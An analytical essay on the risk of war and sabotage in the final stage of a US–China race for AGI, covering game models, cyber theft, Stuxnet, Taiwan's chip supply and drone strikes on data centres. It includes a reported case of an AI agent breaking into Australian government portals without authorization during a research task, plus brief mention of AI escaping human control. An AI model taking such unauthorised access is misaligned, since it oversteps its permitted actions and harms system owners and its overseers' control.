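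He allows for smaller gains. The first state to use AGI in war might seize land that its rival did not consider vital, or briefly cripple the rival's military communications while protecting its own. He also does not rule out a nuclear exchange that begins with two frightened governments in a crisis, though he thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely. Guests interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez likewise argue that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would change little. If that means destroying 95 per cent of the warheads, 20 would survive from an arsenal of 400. The guests see more danger in very fast progress, which could leave a rival too little time to adapt its forces.

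Even if Fearon is right about AGI, governments may not believe him, and Mueller thinks stability depends on what governments believe. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that this creates a problem for anyone who wants to race. A government might race for superintelligence because it expects winning to bring a decisive military advantage. If its rival shares that expectation and puts its own survival first, the rival has a reason to fight. Unless the government thinks its rival is badly mistaken, it can't consistently expect both a decisive advantage and a rival that sees nothing to fear.

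However, the rival may not expect the leader to succeed. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese government shared those doubts, it might not feel threatened as an American project approached success, at least until the results proved it wrong.

Nuclear deterrence also gives no protection against an AI that escapes everyone's control. A reply to critics, published in the magazine AI Frontiers, argues that if a state let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, even its allies would have good reason for alarm. Fearon says he has no considered view on this danger. The danger gives a rival a motive to attack that has little to do with the commitment problem, because the leader could be honest about its intentions and still lose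 control of what it had built.

### Whether the rival could bargain, strike or wait

A leader that can't make its promises of restraint credible might still be able to bargain over the shift in power itself. It could limit the computing power it uses, share the technology, or slow down so that its rival's position declines gradually rather than all at once. The rival would then depend less on the leader's future goodwill. But compliance would be hard to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for RAND, argue that military and civilian AI are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would need access to both sides' military and commercial secrets. If the leader could break a limit unnoticed, its rival would again have to rely on its word. Such a bargain is therefore more likely to work where progress depends on large, visible facilities than where it depends on ideas, which are easy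 to hide.

Mueller's list of possible targets for an attack on a rival's AI programme includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. The methods range from missiles to hacking and assassination. But attacks a state could plausibly deny may be too small to matter. Crippling the whole American AI industry by physical force would take much more than a few small strikes, and Mueller thinks American military power, including its nuclear arsenal, would do much to deter such an attack.

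A runner-up may not need to do so much damage. If one project is far ahead of the rest, delaying it might be enough, and the prospect of retaliation against the runner-up's own laboratories might not deter an attack. Mueller compares this to a chess player giving up a rook to take a queen. The comparison works only if the leader has a single project whose loss would set it back badly. If several companies are close together at the front, an attacker would have to hit all of them.

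Waiting could still be the better choice. Mueller suggests that China might follow a "fast follower" strategy, in which it would let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what they find, and then put it to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then destroy what Chinese spies were trying to collect. Mueller also expects more than a few years to pass between the arrival of AGI and its wide use in economies and armed forces, which would give a follower time.

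A follower has reason to wait only while it expects to catch up. If the leader used its AGI to secure its computers and speed up its own research, the follower might lose its chance within months. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that desperation drove into a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race might feel much the same. But the claim that waiting is worse than attacking looks like the weakest part of the argument while theft remains possible, because a rival that steals the technology undetected gains it without starting a war.

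### Foreseeable, probable and justified

The five premises make an attack foreseeable, in that any competent planner preparing a unilateral bid should consider it. An attack can be foreseeable without being likely or justified. Its probability depends on how often all five premises hold at once. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, all five would hold about 33 per cent of the time. The probability of an attack by this route also can't be higher than that of the least likely premise. For example, if there were only a 10 per cent chance that the runner-up would judge waiting to be worse, the chance of such an attack would be at most 10 per cent.

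The argument also does not justify either side's conduct. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually is not. A preventive attacker has had time to negotiate, and the people it kills may have threatened nobody. If the leader could have foreseen the attack and did nothing to reduce the danger, it bears some responsibility too, but the attacker is no less responsible.

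### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, tried to judge the probability. They worked at RAND, and their later text, as Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes it, names four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that a state expects;
- how well the various preventive strategies would work;
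- how much those strategies would cost;
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the chance that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

The worked example gives numbers for the first three but takes the last for granted by assuming that the leader will fully exploit its strength. Suppose instead that the leader might continue the equal split after it has AGI, which would be worth 4.5 to the runner-up from next year on. If the runner-up also got the whole of this year's prize, peace would be better for it than a war worth 4, as long as it put the chance of exploitation below one in three. Two governments could therefore face the same shift in power and behave differently because one had a worse opinion of its rival.

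According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up. The worked example gives the same result when power shifts in six steps. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that people who advise governments could make a leader more willing to attack by convincing them that AGI will change the world, but that keeping leaders ignorant is hardly an acceptable alternative.

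Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find that preventive war is more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. Contrary to the usual assumption, a state that already had AGI would therefore be more likely to attack than the runner-up.

The commitment problem can also give a state with a monopoly on AGI a reason to attack, because its relative power will decline once its rival catches up. Suppose it would win a war today with a probability of 0.9, but only 0.5 once its rival has AGI too. With the same costs as before, war now is worth 8 to it, while peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The gap of 3.4 is slightly wider than the runner-up's gap of 3 in the original example, although power shifts by the same amount. The monopolist would also have better weapons and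 a good idea of what its rival was trying to build. Intelligence Rising could hardly reveal this danger, because a team wins once it safely develops the final technology and then has no monopoly to defend.

The wording of the conclusion changed between versions. The abstract of the first preprint, dated 2 May 2025, refers throughout to preventive *war*. In its abstract, the retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still calls the probability of *war* low, but says that preventive *attacks* are more likely to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The new wording is more careful, since a state can sabotage a data centre without starting a war. A low probability of war therefore doesn't rule out a high probability of covert attacks that both governments choose to keep quiet about.

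### Root's models of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, models the race as a series of games between the United States and China and reaches a gloomier result. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. In Root's version, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with the American payoff first in each pair.

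| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **The United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging too and 1 by holding back. Sabotage is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 2, when they could have had 3 by holding back. This can happen even if neither government is hostile or mistaken. But if sabotaging a rival that holds back brought sanctions or retaliation that outweighed the extra gain of 1, neither side would have a reason to strike first.

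Root then adds "wonder weapons" (weapons that an AGI breakthrough suddenly makes possible), followed by repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps players cooperate by letting them punish a cheat in later rounds. With the payoffs above, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if each side values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If a wonder weapon raises the reward for successful sabotage from 4 to 8, the required fraction rises to 0.83. If a state also expects the weapon to leave its rival unable to retaliate, the threat won't restrain it, however much it values later rounds.

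Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last model, which includes cumulative dangers to both countries, such as misuse of AI, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that does not do what its makers intended. In the example, suppose any sabotage exposes both sides to an expected loss of 1.5, perhaps because it makes them race with less care. Sabotaging a rival that holds back now brings 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But if the rival will sabotage anyway, sabotaging it too brings 0.5, compared with −0.5 for holding back. There are now two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual sabotage, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. A government should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will.

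Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma, which they think describes the race for superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. They are more hopeful than they could be under Root's early models, because two governments in a trust dilemma need reassurance about each other's intentions more than a way to punish each other.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, another post on LessWrong, shows that the result also depends on whose AI can cause a catastrophe. If only the winner's system is dangerous, pausing is the sole equilibrium only when catastrophe is certain. If the loser's system can also cause one, pausing can be the sole equilibrium over a range of high risks. In the example, restraint likewise becomes the better choice whatever the rival does if each side that defects adds a loss of 1.5 for both. Mutual sabotage then brings 2 − 3 = −1, which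 is worse than the −0.5 for holding back alone. But both governments would have to believe the danger was that large. A government that trusted its own safety measures might put the loss at less than 1, which would leave it in the original dilemma.

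## Cyber attacks: theft, sabotage and hidden strength

A runner-up has more reason to attack when it has little to lose by attacking, and a cyber attack usually puts the least at risk. Cyber attacks could destabilize the last stage of the race in three ways. Theft can erase a lead overnight, sabotage can delay the leader, and an overwhelming advantage in cyber power might be decisive before anyone has AGI. The victim's likely response depends on what it learns, which differs in each case and often comes late.

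### What a thief gains

A thief can take a model's weights or the research secrets behind it. Stolen weights give the thief a finished model at once, but that model becomes outdated when the leader trains a better one. Research secrets take longer to exploit because the thief has to train its own model, though the secrets may also help with several later models.

Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead when a rival copies the weights of the leader's best model. The lead falls to zero that day. But the rival has less computing power, so it progresses half as fast as the leader. Six months after the theft it is three months behind, and after two years the leader is 12 months ahead again.

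How much this matters depends on how close the race is to its end. The table assumes the rival works at half the leader's speed with or without the theft.

| Time from the theft to the leader's success | How long after the leader the rival succeeds, with the theft | How long after, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
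| 1 month | 1 month | 25 months |

The theft saves the rival 24 months in every row, but it matters more late in the race because the leader then has less time alone with the technology. If the leader needs six months to turn the technology into a decisive strategic advantage, a theft two years before the end leaves it ample time, but a theft in the last month lets the rival catch up five months too soon.

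A model stolen late may also be good enough to do AI research. The thief would then gain AI researchers as well as a product, and might progress faster than half speed. But it would still need chips to run them, and with a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run roughly a tenth as many copies.

The victim may not notice the theft, because it still has its own weights and they work as before. A leader that misses a theft may spend months on safety tests, believing it has time for them. If it discovers the theft, it has a reason to cut the tests short or to attack the thief's data centres. Destroying every copy of the stolen weights is close to impossible, but they are of little use without enough chips to run them.

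Poor security makes a lead less useful for safety even if nobody has stolen anything, because the leader can't rule out a theft. If a leader with an apparent 12-month lead sees a 40 per cent chance that an undetected theft has erased it, its expected lead is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 months, but its real lead is either 12 months or nothing. If it paused for six months, it would see a 40 per cent chance of a rival overtaking it.

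In principle, theft could also calm a race. Two equally strong sides have less to fear from a sudden shift in power, so the commitment problem shrinks. But this works only if the leader knows that its rival has caught up. The thief has good reason to hide the theft, since announcing it would invite retaliation and help the leader find out how it happened. The leader might then make demands of a rival it wrongly believes is weak.

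### Sabotage, and what Stuxnet achieved

The best-known case of cyber sabotage against a state's strategic programme is Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged the fast-spinning centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially acknowledged it.

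Estimates of Stuxnet's effect differ widely. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) judged that it might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly one in nine of those installed. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) reported that Obama administration officials thought it had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, while other experts were more sceptical. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) found the evidence of a serious setback inconclusive. Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during that period, and the attack probably taught the Iranians to protect their plants better.

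The officials had access to intelligence that Barzashka lacked, but they also had a reason to think well of their own operation. If experts still disagree years later about how long the delay was, a government planning sabotage can hardly know beforehand whether it will gain two years or nothing.

The runner-up might attack anyway. In the earlier example of a covert attack, a two-year delay was worth about 0.86 to the runner-up, and carrying out the attack reduced its payoff by 0.2. If the attack had an even chance of causing that delay or none at all, the runner-up would still gain about 0.23 on average. It would be worth it for the leader to offer 0.5 to prevent the attack, so the two sides should be able to reach a deal. The runner-up loses less by attacking in secret, but secrecy also makes a deal hard to negotiate. If the runner-up describes the attack it has prepared, the leader will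 block it, and if it describes nothing, the leader may think it is bluffing.

Sabotage usually looks like an ordinary fault to the victim. Centrifuges of the type at Natanz often broke down for ordinary reasons, which helped to disguise the sabotage. Some AI training runs also produce disappointing results without an obvious cause. A laboratory might spend weeks looking for its own mistake before anyone suspected a foreign government. A nervous government might also suspect sabotage when the laboratory had simply made a mistake.

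An exercise in July 2026 illustrates how an attacker can exploit this confusion. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the exercise, which was set during a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. Members of Congress from both parties played the American government. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI software that manages freight. A side won a target by committing at least three more tokens than its opponent.

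The agent first focused on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it also targeted the companies and software that connected them. Finally, it tried to corrupt the data that planners used to schedule cargo. The delays were short, but they came when the United States needed to move its forces. American leaders had to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking.

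The exercise is weak evidence about how China would behave, because the agent could only extrapolate from past operations and published doctrine. Its point about timing is more persuasive. Stopping an AI laboratory for five days would hardly matter two years before the end of a race, but it could cause panic in the last week or during a military confrontation.

Iran's reaction to Stuxnet suggests how a victim might respond once it discovers sabotage. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on expanding the plant. American officials also blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on American banks and the oil company Saudi Aramco over the next few years. A sabotaged AI developer would probably also repair its systems and isolate them, perhaps with its government's help. Greater secrecy would then make its progress harder to follow, so the saboteur might have to decide on its next attack with less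 information.

### Whether cyber power could be decisive by itself

A state might become so good at breaking into computers, and at keeping others out of its own, that it could dictate terms to its rivals without having AGI. It could read their plans, stop their AI projects whenever they came close to success, and threaten their electricity, transport and payments. Games of Intelligence Rising occasionally ended this way, although one of the game's rules allowed for it.

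Advanced AI makes the idea more plausible because a model that finds software flaws can also help to repair them. The first state to have such a model could fix its own systems while its rival's remained vulnerable. Because the advantage would come from this difference in security, even a purely defensive repair programme might worry the rival.

However, getting into many systems is easier than disabling all of them at a chosen moment. Shutting down most of a rival's systems might cripple its economy, but the attacker still couldn't safely dictate terms if any surviving system could launch a nuclear weapon. Fearon makes the same objection to a disarming first strike. A cyber advantage is therefore more likely to be decisive against a rival's AI industry than against its armed forces.

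Before the stronger side used its advantage, the weaker side might notice very little, perhaps only that its own spies were losing access or that its rival was replacing equipment in a hurry. It could respond safely by disconnecting vital systems and keeping older equipment in reserve. It might also let local commanders act without orders from the capital in case communications failed. That would make a disabling attack less useful, but it would also let more people start a war by mistake.

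### Why hidden strength can be more alarming than an army

Governments can count a rival's tanks but not the ways it has found into their networks. They have to guess, and a cautious government will guess high. The rival can't easily correct the guess. It can parade the same missiles every year, but if it demonstrates a way into a network, the defenders will close it. This makes cyber power hard to use as a public warning. It is also hard to limit by treaty, because neither side wants to show an inspector what it has.

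States also use cyber operations more readily than military force, because an intrusion in peacetime breaks fewer norms than even a small air raid. They have always spied on each other, and few governments treat espionage as a reason for war. An intrusion is less dangerous than an air raid, but intrusions are much more frequent, and each one gives the victim another chance to misread the situation.

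The effects of a cyber attack are also harder to predict. Stuxnet infected many thousands of computers that had nothing to do with Natanz. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, destructive software aimed at Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House later estimated the total damage at about 10 billion dollars. An attacker that meant to delay one laboratory could also shut down hospitals or a nuclear-armed state's communications, and the victim would judge the attack by its effects.

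Spying can look like preparation for an attack because both begin with the same access. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan (2017) argues that states often break into foreign networks for defensive reasons, such as early warning, but a state that finds an intruder has to consider that the intruder may be planning something worse. The American response to Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, fits this argument. CSIS notes that the group's long-lasting access to communications, energy, transport and water systems led to an assessment that China was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. That assessment may well be right, since water systems hold few secrets worth stealing. An intrusion at an AI laboratory would be harder to interpret, because the access would be equally useful for spying, theft or sabotage.

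### The unpublished weaknesses of December 2026

At the end of 2026, it emerged that two American AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps messages, payments and passwords private on the internet. A state that could break widely used cryptographic methods would gain cyber power that its rivals might never detect.

The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December from a joint statement by the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, and two other government bodies. They said the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA urged those who run classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). It also warned that adversaries were already collecting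 encrypted information to decrypt later, according to the release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). A weakness discovered now could therefore expose secrets intercepted years ago.

Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the American government. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They will move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They say the weaknesses do not affect the new American post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

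To Washington, this can look like responsible disclosure. Keeping the details secret protects everyone who still uses the old cryptography, including people in China. A government that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have little reason to tell the world to change its cryptography, because every organisation that switches makes its messages harder for American spies to read.

A Chinese official might instead conclude that two leading American companies have given their government knowledge that China lacks, and that nobody in Beijing knows which systems to repair first or how long the Americans have had their head start. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. He also relays a Reuters report that the agency has halted the companies' AI cryptography research.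 Its proposed rules would require researchers who continue such work to have security clearances, and the agency would see their results first. These measures might keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, but from abroad they could also look like a state taking control of a weapon.

Even Americans had trouble interpreting the announcements. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advice to papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier about the mathematics behind the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that those papers are unrelated to the weaknesses. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat, while cryptocurrencies plunged and security companies' shares soared. If experts in the same country, on good terms with both companies, could misunderstand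 the news, a hostile intelligence service under pressure could misunderstand it too.

The American government recently moved its deadline for switching fully to post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030, as Otto notes. A state that knows of a weakness can exploit it only until its target switches, so it has a reason to act sooner. It also can't be sure that no one else knows of the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and two companies have already found weaknesses independently.

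Nobody has publicly shown that any state has used these weaknesses, and the first visible result was a rush to improve defences. If rivals complete the same repairs at about the same time, the episode may leave both safer. The dangerous period is when only one side has made them.

### An intrusion that no state ordered

AI is also likely to increase the number of cyber attacks governments have to interpret. In their joint statement, the NSA and its partner agencies called the widespread use of AI inevitable, including by cybercriminals and America's adversaries. As attacks multiply, a state's hackers will be harder to distinguish from other attackers, and officials investigating hundreds of incidents will have more chances to blame the wrong culprit.

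Some cyber attacks have no human culprit. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian health agency before turning to the Medicare portal.

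SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. He described the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics and said investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and confirmed that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

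The breach did little harm, but the response was slow. OpenAI reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, when it wrote to an email address meant for tips from the public. Staff took almost 36 hours to begin examining the message. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

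Australia is an American ally, and Albanese responded by calling OpenAI's chief executive to complain. A similar intrusion into a Chinese ministry during a confrontation over AGI would be far more dangerous. Chinese investigators might trace it to a leading American laboratory and reasonably suspect that the American government had ordered it. If they had asked OpenAI about such a breach within the first few weeks, the company might have denied it in good faith because its staff did not yet know. Later evidence of the breach would have made that denial look like a lie.

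Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI's agents breached the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department as well as the Medicare portal. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, and says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the Australian activity for urgent review. These measures make a repeat less likely at one company, but a rival government would still have to take the company's word that they worked.

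### Cyber operations as a substitute for force

States have so far rarely gone to war over cyber attacks. In *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20, most of it mild. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), they and Benjamin Jensen, who later helped to run the CSIS exercise, found that cyber operations seldom extracted concessions. States more often used them to spy, disrupt and send signals without escalating a dispute.

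People also seem less willing to retaliate with force when damage comes from a cyber attack. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found this in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019) when they described attacks with similar effects but different means to samples of Americans. After a cyber attack, a leader who wants to avoid war may therefore face less public pressure to start one.

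Cyber attacks can replace military action. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory air strike, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computer systems instead. Nobody died, and the dispute did not turn into a war. A runner-up that could delay a rival's AI project with a cyber attack might see no need to bomb the project.

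This research seriously challenges the idea that cyber attacks by themselves make war likely, but it is less reassuring about the endgame of an AI race. The studies cover attacks that became public, between states that expected to remain rivals afterwards. None of the victims believed that a stolen file or a ruined machine would soon put it permanently under another country's power. The survey respondents were also not leaders who had to decide within days whether their country was about to lose its independence.

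A cyber attack can replace military force only while it might achieve the same aim. If the leader isolates its systems and repairs the damage, the runner-up may have to choose between accepting defeat and using weapons. According to Sanger, American officials hoped that Stuxnet would help persuade Israel not to bomb Iran's nuclear plants. Israel held back for years, for several reasons, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States both bombed Natanz. AI could advance much faster than Iran's enrichment programme did, so sabotage might delay the runner-up's choice by only a few months.

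## Military force: mobilisation, Taiwan, data centres and nuclear weapons

When hacking stops working, the runner-up's next move depends on how its armed forces compare with the leader's. An imbalance in favour of either side can destabilise the last stage of the race.

### How military strength tempts each side

A runner-up with the stronger army may go to war while it still has that advantage. In the earlier example of the commitment problem, war today was worth 4 to a runner-up with an even chance of winning, while peace was worth at most 1. War would be worth 6 if the chance of winning were 0.7, but only 1 if it were 0.2. A runner-up that weak would have no reason to start a war, because the best available peace would be worth just as much.

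A leader in the AI race with the stronger army has little reason to slow down, because it thinks an attack is unlikely. Suppose the leader would lose 2 points by stopping to negotiate and 5 points by being attacked. If it sees a 50 per cent chance of an attack, it would lose 2.5 points on average by pressing ahead, so it negotiates. If its army cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the average loss falls to 0.5 points, and it presses ahead. Its rivals may be too weak for open war, but they can still sabotage the project, look for allies or build more nuclear weapons. The leader will probably see all of this as hostile.

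The United States and China fit both descriptions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in 2024 the United States spent 997 billion dollars on its armed forces and China 314 billion. It put the American military stockpile at about 3,700 nuclear warheads in January 2025, against about 600 for China. This advantage could make American leaders feel safe in racing ahead. But a war over Taiwan would take place next to China and thousands of kilometres from the American mainland. The Pentagon counted more than 370 ships and submarines in the Chinese navy in 2024, while the American navy had just under 300 and had to cover the whole world. China, the runner-up in the AI race, may therefore be stronger around Taiwan, where most of the leader's best chips come from.

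Nobody knows who would win a war over Taiwan. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 rounds of a CSIS war game in which a Chinese invasion usually failed, with heavy losses on every side. If Chinese leaders thought they had an advantage near Taiwan and expected AGI to erase it, they would have a reason to use that advantage soon.

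### Mobilisation

Mobilising troops slows an AI project only if the leader gives in, since the chips keep running. The threat is credible because mobilising is expensive and backing down afterwards is humiliating.

China would probably need weeks or months to prepare a full invasion of Taiwan, and satellites would detect the build-up of ships and fuel. The United States would probably move its own forces closer in response. It did so in March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan before the island's presidential election. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, and the crisis ended without fighting.

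In 1996, neither government believed that it was about to fall permanently behind. In an AI endgame, the leader could use the weeks that a mobilisation takes to finish its work. If the runner-up's army needs eight weeks to get ready and the leader's laboratory needs six to finish, mobilising only warns the leader to hurry. A runner-up that understood this might skip mobilisation, which is slow and visible and leaves time for talks, and take some quicker action instead.

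### Taiwan and the supply of chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced AI chips. The Tony Blair Institute points out that Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, depends on TSMC, and that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on data centres that use the chips. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan.

China could cut off this supply by blockading Taiwan, without attacking the factories. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' worth of natural gas, which generates much of its electricity. Seizing the factories would be harder and might gain China little, because they need parts, chemicals and technicians from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, can reportedly disable them remotely.

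A blockade would leave the leader with every chip it already had, so its effect would depend on how many more the leader needed. Suppose the leader's computing power normally triples every year and building AGI takes a fixed amount. If AGI is 12 months away, the leader needs three times the computing power it has today. With only a tenth of the usual new chips arriving, it has 1.2 times today's level after a year and reaches three times after about 33 months, a delay of 21 months. If an attacker instead destroys 90 per cent of the existing chips but new ones keep arriving as usual, computing power falls to 0.1 times today's level, recovers to 2.1 times within a year and reaches three times after about 15 months, a delay of only three months.

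| Time the leader still needed | Delay from losing 90% of new chips | Delay from losing 90% of existing chips | Delay from losing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 21 months | 3 months | 25 months |
| 6 months | 17 months | 5 months | 25 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 7 months | 25 months |

A blockade is therefore most useful early, when the runner-up has the least evidence that the leader is close. By the time the evidence is strong, the leader may have installed nearly all the chips it needs. Better software would shorten every delay in the table, because the leader could do the same work with fewer chips.

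The leader could also reallocate its chips. If its best laboratory had been using a quarter of the country's AI computing power, the government could immediately quadruple the laboratory's share by giving it the rest. That increase is larger than a normal year's growth. A blockade that frightened the US government into doing this might speed up the project it was meant to slow, at least for the first year. A government would be unlikely to do this in peacetime because other companies and their customers would lose their computing power.

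The United States would probably also respond with sanctions, naval escorts for merchant ships, or a blockade of China's oil imports. Chinese AI developers would suffer too, because many of them use chips made in Taiwan, though China's own factories could keep producing less advanced ones. The American government would also have trouble working out China's motive. China has claimed Taiwan for decades and has never ruled out taking it by force, so it might blockade the island for reasons unrelated to AGI. American officials who believed AGI was the reason might seek a settlement about AI and find that China wanted something else.

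### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran struck data centres in the Gulf in 2026. On 28 February American and Israeli forces killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Early on 1 March, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran said it had targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in supporting its enemy's military and intelligence activities.

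In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), AWS said that the strikes had damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that putting out fires had caused water damage. The company warned that it expected recovery "to be prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). It advised customers to restore their backups in other parts of the world, "ideally in Europe", 404 Media reported.

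Iran hit the sites several more times. *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware) reports that during a later truce AWS still thought it could repair them within months. But on 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE availability zones, each a group of data centres with its own power supply. Haranas (2026) adds in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in more than one zone.

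The attacks on those sites were worse than AWS had first expected, but they were a modest loss for Amazon as a whole, because customers could move to other regions and the company had committed 220 billion dollars to new infrastructure in 2026. A strike on an AI developer's data centre would similarly be unlikely to destroy its model, because the developer can keep copies of the weights in several countries. It would still lose the chips, which it can't copy, and could run and train less until it found others.

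The episode is weaker evidence of whether states would attack each other's AI projects, because Iran was already at war and was trying to punish its enemies and their partners rather than slow the development of AGI. The sites also provided ordinary cloud services, in addition to any military ones.

The attacks were also cheap. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes someone asking who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out. One small drone probably wouldn't destroy a whole campus, but it might hit the transformers or cooling equipment, and the chips can't run without both.

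The Gulf governments seem more likely to protect their data centres than to stop building them. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) expects no retreat from AI, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering putting data centres underground. After a runner-up's first strike, the remaining data centres may therefore become harder to hit.

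### Striking a nuclear power's data centres

The Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, notes that most American and Chinese data centres will be inside their own countries, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Location protects them mainly because attackers would fear the response. The buildings are no stronger than those in the Gulf, and Defense.info argues that the data centres a few miles from the Pentagon are just as vulnerable and more concentrated.

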